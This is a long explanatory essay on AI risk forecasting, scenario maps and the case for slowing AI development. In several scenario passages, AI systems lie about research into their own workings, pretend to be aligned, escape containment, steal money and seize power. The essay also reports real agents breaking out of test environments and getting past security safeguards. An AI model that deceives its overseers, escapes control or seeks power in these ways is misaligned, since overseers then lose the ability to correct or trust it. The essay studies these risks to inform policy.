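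Carlsmith had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence for his number, because he had kept the two versions consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. His better reply was that some claims really do have several parts. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny, and a forecaster who refused to multiply would badly overestimate it. He thought the argument about AI had at least three parts: powerful AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to deal with it.

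Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, made similar objections to the 2.6% estimate. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, but Harms replied that intending to do this doesn't guarantee doing it well enough. To show how stages can mislead, he divided the next century into years and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. These odds sound cautious but imply a 63% chance that everyone dies over the century, so adding stages can exaggerate danger as easily as hide it. He also pointed out that the five stages left out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing power to AI. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.

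*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that estimating in stages systematically gives answers that are too low. Kaufman had earlier defended the method, after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive a frozen person. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one likely route to success. He also noted that businesses successfully use stages to predict how many people will become customers, and thought two examples of failure couldn't show whether the method usually helps.

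The comparison with business is limited because a company can count how many visitors to its website open an account and how many of those buy something, but nobody has a similar record of superintelligent AI escaping containment. Dividing the question into stages doesn't supply that data, though it still shows where two people disagree.

### What the total depends on

A total probability means little without a precise outcome and a deadline. Carlsmith's total of 5% is close to the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but the two cover different outcomes and periods. Carlsmith's is for catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070. The moderate optimist's figure, from Cappelen and colleagues, covers thousands of years and includes misuse by terrorists and a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

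The tree also needs a branch for routes that nobody has thought of, with a sensible probability. Setting that probability too low amounts to assuming the list is complete, while setting it too high can leave the other branches with little effect on the result. In an early version of Kaufman's estimate, various kinds of "other" failure added up to a 75% chance that the procedure wouldn't work. The tree should also show any shared cause as a separate event, so that readers can see which estimates depend on it.

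To make a decision, the analyst has to calculate the total for each option and allow for any intervention that affects more than one branch. For example, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them evades the device and destroys humanity.

Suppose that, without the device, oversight and a ban each have a 50% chance of failing, so both fail 25% of the time. With the device, oversight has a 40% chance of failing, but a ban has a 70% chance of failing because the device prevents the accident. Both now fail 28% of the time, so the device slightly increases the danger. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives immediately and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They recommend planning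 how to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban.

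## Which futures do current scenario maps show?

Carlsmith gave every step of his argument a probability. Most people who map the future of AI describe a few possible courses of events without probabilities, sometimes month by month. Five of these maps come from a group of forecasters, MIRI, a European think tank, the British government, and a research team with ties to US intelligence. Some futures, such as an arms race or a loss of control, appear in several maps. The maps differ more in what determines which future happens.

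### How the mapmakers chose their futures

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a single story that branches near the end. They based it on trends, wargames, expert comments and their own forecasting experience. Their stated goal is to predict accurately, not to make recommendations. The amount of detail works against that goal, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

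In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, accepts this trade-off. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed, and Lifland thinks a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The story's dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began *The future of AI* with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with help from 20 experts.

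CFG treated futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows as "irrelevant" and left them out. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely." How often open models lead to disaster in these scenarios therefore reflects that editorial decision, not an estimate of likelihood.

CFG maps its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and who leads it (one dominant developer or several competing ones). Four quadrants can't separate five scenarios with two endings each, so the scenarios also depend on the other factors.

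The Government Office for Science used a similar method for both editions of its scenarios. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. The team scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, and describes five of them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reduced strategies that other people had proposed, often vaguely, to four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They used these four responses to organise about 400 research questions for MIRI and others to work on.

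Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, based their four scenarios on a survey. They divided the subject into 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed, and 47 conditions within them, such as a fast takeoff. People ranging from AI safety researchers to enthusiasts submitted 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives more than 15 million combinations, so the team worked with pairs of conditions, averaging the two scores in each pair. An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, which became the scenarios.

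Those averages can't serve as probabilities. Artificial general intelligence scored 51% for likelihood and a competitive takeoff 55%, so the pair averaged 53%. But the probability of both happening can't exceed that of the less likely one, so it is at most 51%, and it is 28% if the two are independent. The individual scores aren't ordinary probabilities either. Respondents gave 42% to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to more than 40 years, which adds up to 151% for mutually exclusive outcomes.

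The algorithm also grouped conditions by how similar their scores were, without considering whether one would cause another. A fast takeoff scored 88 out of 100 for impact, and international cooperation scored 13. None of the four final scenarios combines them, although cooperation might matter most during a fast takeoff.

### What decides between the branches

In *AI 2027*, before the story branches, AI agents automate most of the research at OpenBrain, an invented American company, and make its progress ten times faster. The company then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 lies about research into its own workings and tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers discover the deception, the public finds out, and the people in charge have to choose whether to slow down. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next*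 (2025) summarises the dilemma: the evidence of misalignment is speculative, and China is only months behind.

Capability is therefore a given for most of the story and a choice at the fork. In Barnett and Scher's tree it depends on choices throughout:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
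- **Light-Touch:** governments leave most decisions to the companies.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

The last of these requires each project to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to see its progress and disrupt it.

CFG's forks are more varied. In its Plateau scenario, the leading company bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors leave and people make do with modest tools. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and hackers use it after someone removes its safeguards. In Arms Race, China's president chooses between invading Taiwan and blockading it. In Diplomacy, researchers either learn to detect deception in AI systems or lose the ability to read the systems' reasoning.

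In both endings of CFG's Take-Off, AI systems effectively run the world by 2030. The endings differ in whether those systems ever shared human goals. People in the story can't tell whether they did, so they have no useful decision left to make when the story forks. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when executives ignored a few of their researchers who suspected that the models were only pretending to be aligned. A government that studies only the fork would therefore prepare to act too late.

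The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios by how far AI has advanced in 2030. Scenarios in the same group differ on other uncertainties. For example, AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but people stay involved in most tasks in the first, while companies automate many whole jobs in the second. The team deliberately assumed no new UK policy in any of the scenarios.

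| Map | Is capability a choice? | Does it give likelihoods? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Only from the fork onwards | For the dates of milestones, but not for the endings |
| Barnett and Scher | Yes, for governments | No, but it rates the risks of each response |
| CFG | Mostly not, except in Diplomacy and one ending of Arms Race | No |
| Government Office for Science | No | No |
| Kilian and colleagues | No | Scores for separate conditions, which aren't probabilities |

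### Where the branches end

Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the race ending, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls this the only realistic path in the scenario and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo's group later published its preferred scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown.

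CFG offers a wider range:

| Scenario | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter (2029): AI is cheap, useful and ordinary | Decentralised mayhem (2029): cyberattacks are constant, and governments ban the release of large open models |
| Big AI | The agent economy (2028): AI agents do much office work, and people can choose between suppliers | Silicon blackmail (2028): American companies put pressure on Europe by withdrawing their services |
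| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia (2032): a treaty licenses advanced AI, and economies grow quickly | Unstable pause (2031): the US and China begin to relax their limits on deployment |
| Arms Race | Hot war (2028): China invades Taiwan, and the US threatens a nuclear response | Multipolar world (2029): three blocs inspect one another |
| Take-Off | The cognitive revolution (2032): AI runs a rich world while people decide what they want from it | Loss of control (2032): AI systems seize power, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left |

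Most of these scenarios stop before the world reaches a lasting state. "Hot war" ends before anyone knows whether the nuclear threat will work, and the truce in "Multipolar world" may last only a few years. Only "Loss of control" clearly ends in an absorbing state, meaning one that the world can't leave. People are still alive when that story ends, living comfortably in enclaves they can't leave, but their birth rate has collapsed.

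Barnett and Scher summarise the dangers of each response with ratings based on their own analysis:

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The tree diagram shows how one response could lead to another and, according to its caption, assumes that people avoid catastrophe at every step. Without the caption, a reader could badly misjudge the risk of a long path, because the diagram makes all paths look equally safe. If a path has three stages and each carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the chance of reaching the end is only about 51%.

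The ratings don't account for how hard each response is to bring about. Off Switch and Halt gets the best ratings, but a separate list of its drawbacks includes "difficult to implement" and the slower arrival of AI's benefits. Its single "Mid" rating for lock-in also covers two different cases. MIRI's *Summary* explains that lock-in is a more severe risk if a halt follows something like a US National Project, because one side then already has a decisive advantage. MIRI thinks the risk is fairly low if countries build the off switch together.

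The Government Office for Science draws each scenario as a shape on a chart with six axes. These are the scores from its text:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
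| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The charts are useful for comparing scenarios one axis at a time, but the overall size of a scenario's shape means nothing, because a high score is good for security and bad for job displacement. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both have a total score of 18. In the first, unemployment rises to recession levels and most of the profits go abroad. In the second, an AI system with concealed goals controls critical systems.

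### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates several times. In December 2025 it released a new forecasting model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. The model made more allowance for limits on electricity, chips and data centres. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert quoted by HotNews.ro, thought people were beginning to notice how much real-world inertia would delay social change.

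The dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August and changed their method. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and assume the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. Doubling that gain once makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

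The biggest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. Once it arrives, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

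Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The lead is uncertain, since METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

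The milestones differ from one update to the next, so these dates don't form a single series, but anyone who had planned around the December model would have had to redo their plans within a year. The fork didn't need revising, because Agent-4's makers face the same choice whenever it arrives, although China may by then be further behind or already ahead.

### The older maps in December 2026

CFG's Plateau scenario has already proved wrong. It describes progress levelling off by late 2026 because developers lack good data, but METR found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios are still possible, because progress in them slows only after 2028. However, the lowest score on the Office's capability axis is for AI that can't drive scientific breakthroughs by itself in 2030, and AI is already making them in mathematics.

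CFG's Take-Off has held up better. In it, AI makes overall progress at the leading companies 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated for Anthropic in the autumn. However, Big AI has the same speed-up slightly earlier, so the figure doesn't show which of the two is more accurate. They differ on originality, since AI in Big AI still can't come up with promising research ideas in 2028. The results in mathematics are evidence against Big AI, while Epoch AI's test, in which models failed to match a new human training method, is some evidence for it.

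Parts of the other scenarios have happened too, though in a different order. In Arms Race, a company's new model finds unknown flaws in widely used software in the second half of 2026, and the US president starts a secret national project. The model's nearest real counterpart, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April. In Diplomacy, a public AI agent escapes in late 2027, steals about $140,000 and prompts the president to call for a pause in deployment. Real models broke into outside systems during security tests more than a year earlier. In the clearest pause of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model.

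The fastest British scenario now looks less extreme than it was probably meant to. In Take-Off, published in June, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues think something similar has roughly even odds of happening before 2028. The middle scenarios also look slow. In them, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that take a person a month or longer. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours. At the current rate, that figure would pass 167 hours, a working month, around September 2027, though it applies only to tasks with checkable answers and a 50% success rate. A department that has tested a policy against all five scenarios still doesn't know whether the policy would work if AI advanced that quickly.

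The survey by Kilian and colleagues is the most outdated. In three of its four futures, advanced AI arrives after 2042. It arrives sooner only in Emergence, which had the lowest likelihood and the highest impact. But the survey defined advanced AI as general agents that can complete a substantial share of cognitive tasks, and the agents of 2026 arguably meet that definition.

### Futures that nobody drew

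MIRI considered Light-Touch similar to the situation in April 2026. By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on capability and Anthropic was delaying its own training. If several companies kept an agreement to slow down without government enforcement, the result wouldn't fit any of MIRI's four responses. None of the other maps follows such an agreement through to its outcome either. The agreement may be unstable, since each company would gain by breaking it, but Threat of Sabotage has a branch even though its stability is also doubtful.

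Another missing future is one where most organisations hardly use extremely capable AI. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI spreads further, but acknowledges that laws, habits or distrust could prevent this. All its scenarios above the lowest capability score have an adoption score of at least 4. CFG's Unstable pause scenario comes closest, but in that scenario governments keep the best models from the public.

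The British scenarios also never combine the highest capability with good security, although their authors say that better futures are possible with the right intervention. CFG describes such a future in Licensed utopia, which requires a warning shot that does little damage, a breakthrough in detecting deception, and a treaty that both the United States and China sign.

None of the five maps follows a successful halt long enough to show the harm that waiting could cause. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI as a drawback, but no branch includes a pandemic in the twentieth year of a moratorium or deaths from diseases that a safe AI might have cured.

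## Why might delay lead to a better outcome?

A halt can do harm, so anyone who argues for delay has to show what the extra time would achieve. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, makes the case in his 2026 essay on restraining AI development. It has three premises:

- Making AI safe takes time.
- Some levels of capability are unsafe until people have done that work.
- People can gain the time by holding back the capability frontier.

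If developers are on course to reach a dangerous level of capability before the safety work is ready, restraint could prevent a catastrophe. But it has to slow capability more than safety work, because slowing both equally would only postpone the catastrophe.

Some people accept that such futures are realistic but still oppose any serious restraint. Carlsmith replies that their plan for those futures is, in effect, to die. That is a good reason to want another plan, but it doesn't show how likely those futures are or whether restraint would work in them.

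### How much time, and for what?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time for alignment research, better tests, methods for seeing what happens inside a model, and operational work such as monitoring and secure test environments.

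In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. Other plans need even more time. Carlsmith thinks it would take over a decade to enhance human brains biologically and then wait for the enhanced people to solve alignment.

The people building AI increasingly accept the premise that some capability levels are unsafe without this work. In September 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far short of extinction, which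 is the danger that the argument for very long delays depends on.

### Delaying development or deployment

Halden's board could keep its new model from customers for six months while the company still uses it internally every day. Whether that counts as a delay depends on which danger the board is worried about.

| What the company delays | Dangers this reduces | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
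| Release to customers | Misuse by customers, accidents in customers' systems | Theft, escape from a test, misuse by staff, sabotage of later models |
| Its own use of the model for AI research | Sabotage of later models, progress too fast for people to follow | Theft, escape from a test |
| Training the model | Every danger from that model | Dangers from existing models and from other companies |

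Postponing a release would not have prevented OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026. Its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. The pause in evaluation complicates Halden's plan to spend six months testing its model, because staff have to run the model to test it. They need secure test environments before they begin.

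Anthropic's November 2026 measures apply to all three rows of the table. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it also won't use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training.

Lifland's estimates suggest that the two-week wait could matter more than the six-week pretraining delay. The pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout AI's takeoff, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait slows the loop in which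 each model helps to build the next. An August 2026 article on the blog Noahpinion suggests that, at full speed, this loop could produce jumps in capability as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking every week, or even every day, before any model is released.

### Slowing down alone

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer or country can practise without anyone else's agreement, from collective restraint, in which several developers or countries slow down because of a law, a treaty or pressure on one another.

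A leading developer can "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety, but it can wait only as long as the head start lasts. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One American company could therefore wait a few months before a rival caught up, and all of them together could wait perhaps a year. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wants would meet or exceed that limit. Lifland wants a delay of many years, far beyond the limit, and therefore thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

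A developer can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Its leaders may be unwilling to risk destroying humanity themselves, even if somebody else will take the same risk. They may also hope to reduce the pressure on other developers or set an example. A company that drops out can put more of its staff on safety research and publish the results, but the developers still in the race are as dangerous as before.

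Restraint has worked in some fields and failed in others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The AI companies are commercial rivals, like Boeing and Airbus, and have more money at stake.

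### Slowing down together

Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about restraint between countries, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. Governments already require airlines and nuclear power stations to provide detailed evidence that they are safe. He thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to provide at least as much, and that a neutral body should check that evidence before development continues.

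No government has authority over both the United States and China, so restraint between countries would depend on treaties, inspections, export controls or threats. Computing power is the easiest thing to control because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading countries stop and a secret project has a tenth of their computing power, it needs 3.3 halvings to catch up (2^3.3 ≈ 10), which takes about 27 months. With a hundredth, it needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years.

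A pause might slow the search for better algorithms, while AI researchers might speed it up, so these time estimates are rough. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably gain a few years, and possibly more, by controlling chips, but he doubts that it could gain decades.

### Building the brakes

People can prepare to slow AI development without deciding to slow it. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they don't want a pause.

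Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". To illustrate its appeal with invented numbers, suppose the next step in AI has a one-in-five chance of carrying a 50% risk of extinction, which a pause would cut to 10%, and is otherwise safe. If people can recognise the dangerous case and pause only then, they lower the overall risk by 0.2 × 40, or 8 percentage points, and lose no time when the step is safe. If their tests detect the danger only half the time, the gain falls to 4 points.

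However, the means of slowing AI development have drawbacks. An inspection system gives somebody power even when nobody is using it to stop anything. It also takes time to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger before starting may not have inspectors ready when the proof arrives.

### A race between two countries

Journalists and researchers often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith, drawing on work by Katja Grace, thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is.

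He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. From country A's perspective, the risk of extinction is 50% if A builds it first and 60% if its rival B does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between one led by A and one led by B.

Carlsmith gives only the risks, so to compare A's choices, suppose A values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world B leads at 60, and a shared world at 80. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

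| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 24) ÷ 2 = 37 |

If B rushes, A should rush too, because 37 is better than 24. If B holds back, A should also hold back, because leading the world isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk (A gets 72 by holding back and 50 by rushing). If B has the same preferences, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both rush and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each give up and chase a hare.

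In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above about 37%. If A's leaders assume that B will cheat, they will rush, which gives B a good reason to rush too. Carlsmith wants countries to signal that they are willing to cooperate for as long as cooperation is still possible.

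Either of two changes turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A values a world led by B at 5 instead of 60. A shared world is then worth 52.5 to A, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 52.5, or about 47. Rushing alone is still worth 50, so A will rush even if it is sure that B won't. A will do this whenever it values B's world at less than about 11.

Or suppose that A still values B's world at 60, but going slowly lowers the risk only to 40%. Mutual restraint is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48, again less than 50. In both cases A would prefer mutual restraint to a race, so an agreement could help, but only if somebody enforced it. Without enforcement, a side whose rival holds back does best by holding back too only if delay lowers the risk a good deal and each side could tolerate a world led by the other.

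The race can also be easier to stop than a stag hunt. The table assumes that only the winner's AI matters. Suppose instead that both countries build superintelligence, that either one's failure would kill everyone, and that the failures are independent. Humanity then survives a race only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. If B rushes, rushing is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16 to A, less than the 24 from holding back, so A should hold back whatever B does. In an essay for Time (2023), Grace lists other factors that could change the game, including how much one side's safety work protects everyone.

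An agreement to hold back doesn't work if one player doesn't believe in the danger. If B's leaders think the risk is zero, they value rushing alone at 100 and mutual restraint at 80. They also value a race at 80, because they expect to win half the time, so an agreement would only delay them. Better enforcement might stop them from rushing, but they wouldn't want to sign. Evidence that might change their minds could help more than redrafting the treaty.

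The employees' letter doesn't show whether the AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company would want everybody to slow down. The games differ in whether a company would keep an agreement to slow down once it was confident that its rivals were keeping it.

### Power and rivals

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Regulation within a country need not do so. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers still compete. Rival countries would have a harder time finding a neutral inspector. If the United States had to show an international body how a new model works, it would expect the details to reach China. The countries could avoid that problem by sharing everything in a single project, or one of them could become strong enough to impose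 rules on the rest. Either way, a very small group might control the most powerful AI.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, putting expiry dates on their powers, and requiring them to work openly. He also points out that an unrestrained race might leave one company or government dominant. Restraint could still concentrate power, but how much depends on the form it takes. A company that drops out of the race hardly concentrates power, while a worldwide ban on secret algorithmic research might require frightening levels of surveillance.

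Critics of Amodei's proposals have a more immediate complaint about power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially if it is led by a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is an objection to letting Amodei choose the speed, and it is compatible with slowing down.

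Many opponents of delay are more afraid of China. Amodei shares some of this fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down without losing the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models better against theft. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments, and that permanent authoritarian rule is too serious a danger to ignore.

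In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because he thinks nobody has specified how large the lead would be or how a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Applied to the race example, his objection is that nobody has shown why A should value B's world so little.

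A large American lead could be dangerous too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals who see American AI as a threat to their survival might take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States demonstrate that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other nations' survival. This restraint concerns how AI is used, so a country could practise it without slowing development.

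Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Compared with Amodei's plan, this risks more of the US lead in return for a better chance of an agreement. The choice between the two plans depends largely on how long it takes to make AI safe. The US lead may be nearly long enough if Amodei is right that a year or two would do, but no plausible lead would be enough if it takes ten years.

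### Overhang, backlash and lost benefits

An overhang is progress that builds up unused and then takes effect suddenly. If companies stopped training new models for two years while the supply of computing power doubled each year, they would resume with four times as much computing power and could skip the intermediate models that people would have learned from. Delaying only deployment can also create an overhang, because the companies' internal models would keep improving while the public saw old ones.

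The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that if researchers avoid a training method that makes models more useful, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be slower now but faster later. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that progress compounds, so a small acceleration today can bring the first lethal system much closer.

How much time a delay gains depends on how quickly developers catch up afterward. If they made up 18 months of progress soon after a two-year pause, the pause would gain six months and cause a dangerous jump in capability. The rules of the pause could reduce the jump by limiting computing power during it and making developers resume in stages. Carlsmith prefers this kind of restraint, continued at each new level of capability, to a single pause followed by the same race.

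Attempts at restraint can also provoke a backlash that leaves people less willing to slow down later. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, in response to Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". By November, however, the US had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't itself slow AI development, but the two countries will need a way to talk if they intend to restrain each other.

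Carlsmith expects political will to change as AI affects more people directly, so he doesn't regard today's refusals as final. But he accepts that badly designed efforts could polarise opinion without making anyone safer, or waste work that would have done more good elsewhere. This is one reason he disagrees with activists who would give up technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.

Delay also postpones whatever good a safe and powerful AI would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long delay could put many other families in the same position. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a well-run delay would probably reduce the risk enough to justify postponing these benefits, especially if we count future generations. He also warns against demanding something close to proof of safety before development resumes, because people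 would still face other dangers while they waited.

### If loss of control isn't a serious risk

The argument for delay depends on the premise that people could lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes two schools of thought that reject or play down this premise.

Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without causing extinction or overturning the basic order of economies and states. If the doctrine's believers are right, the premise about unsafe levels of capability is false, at least for catastrophes of that size, and a long delay would give up large benefits for very little. Amadori and colleagues also list AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate of a 0% risk of extinction.

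Believers in the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence to arrive soon, be enormously powerful and stay under its makers' control. The first country to build it could then disarm all the others. Suppose A puts its own risk of extinction at 5% and values a world led by B at 10. Rushing alone is worth 95, while mutual restraint is worth at most 55, even if it removes the risk entirely. To these believers, almost any delay looks like a mistake unless they can be sure the rival will be further behind when it ends.

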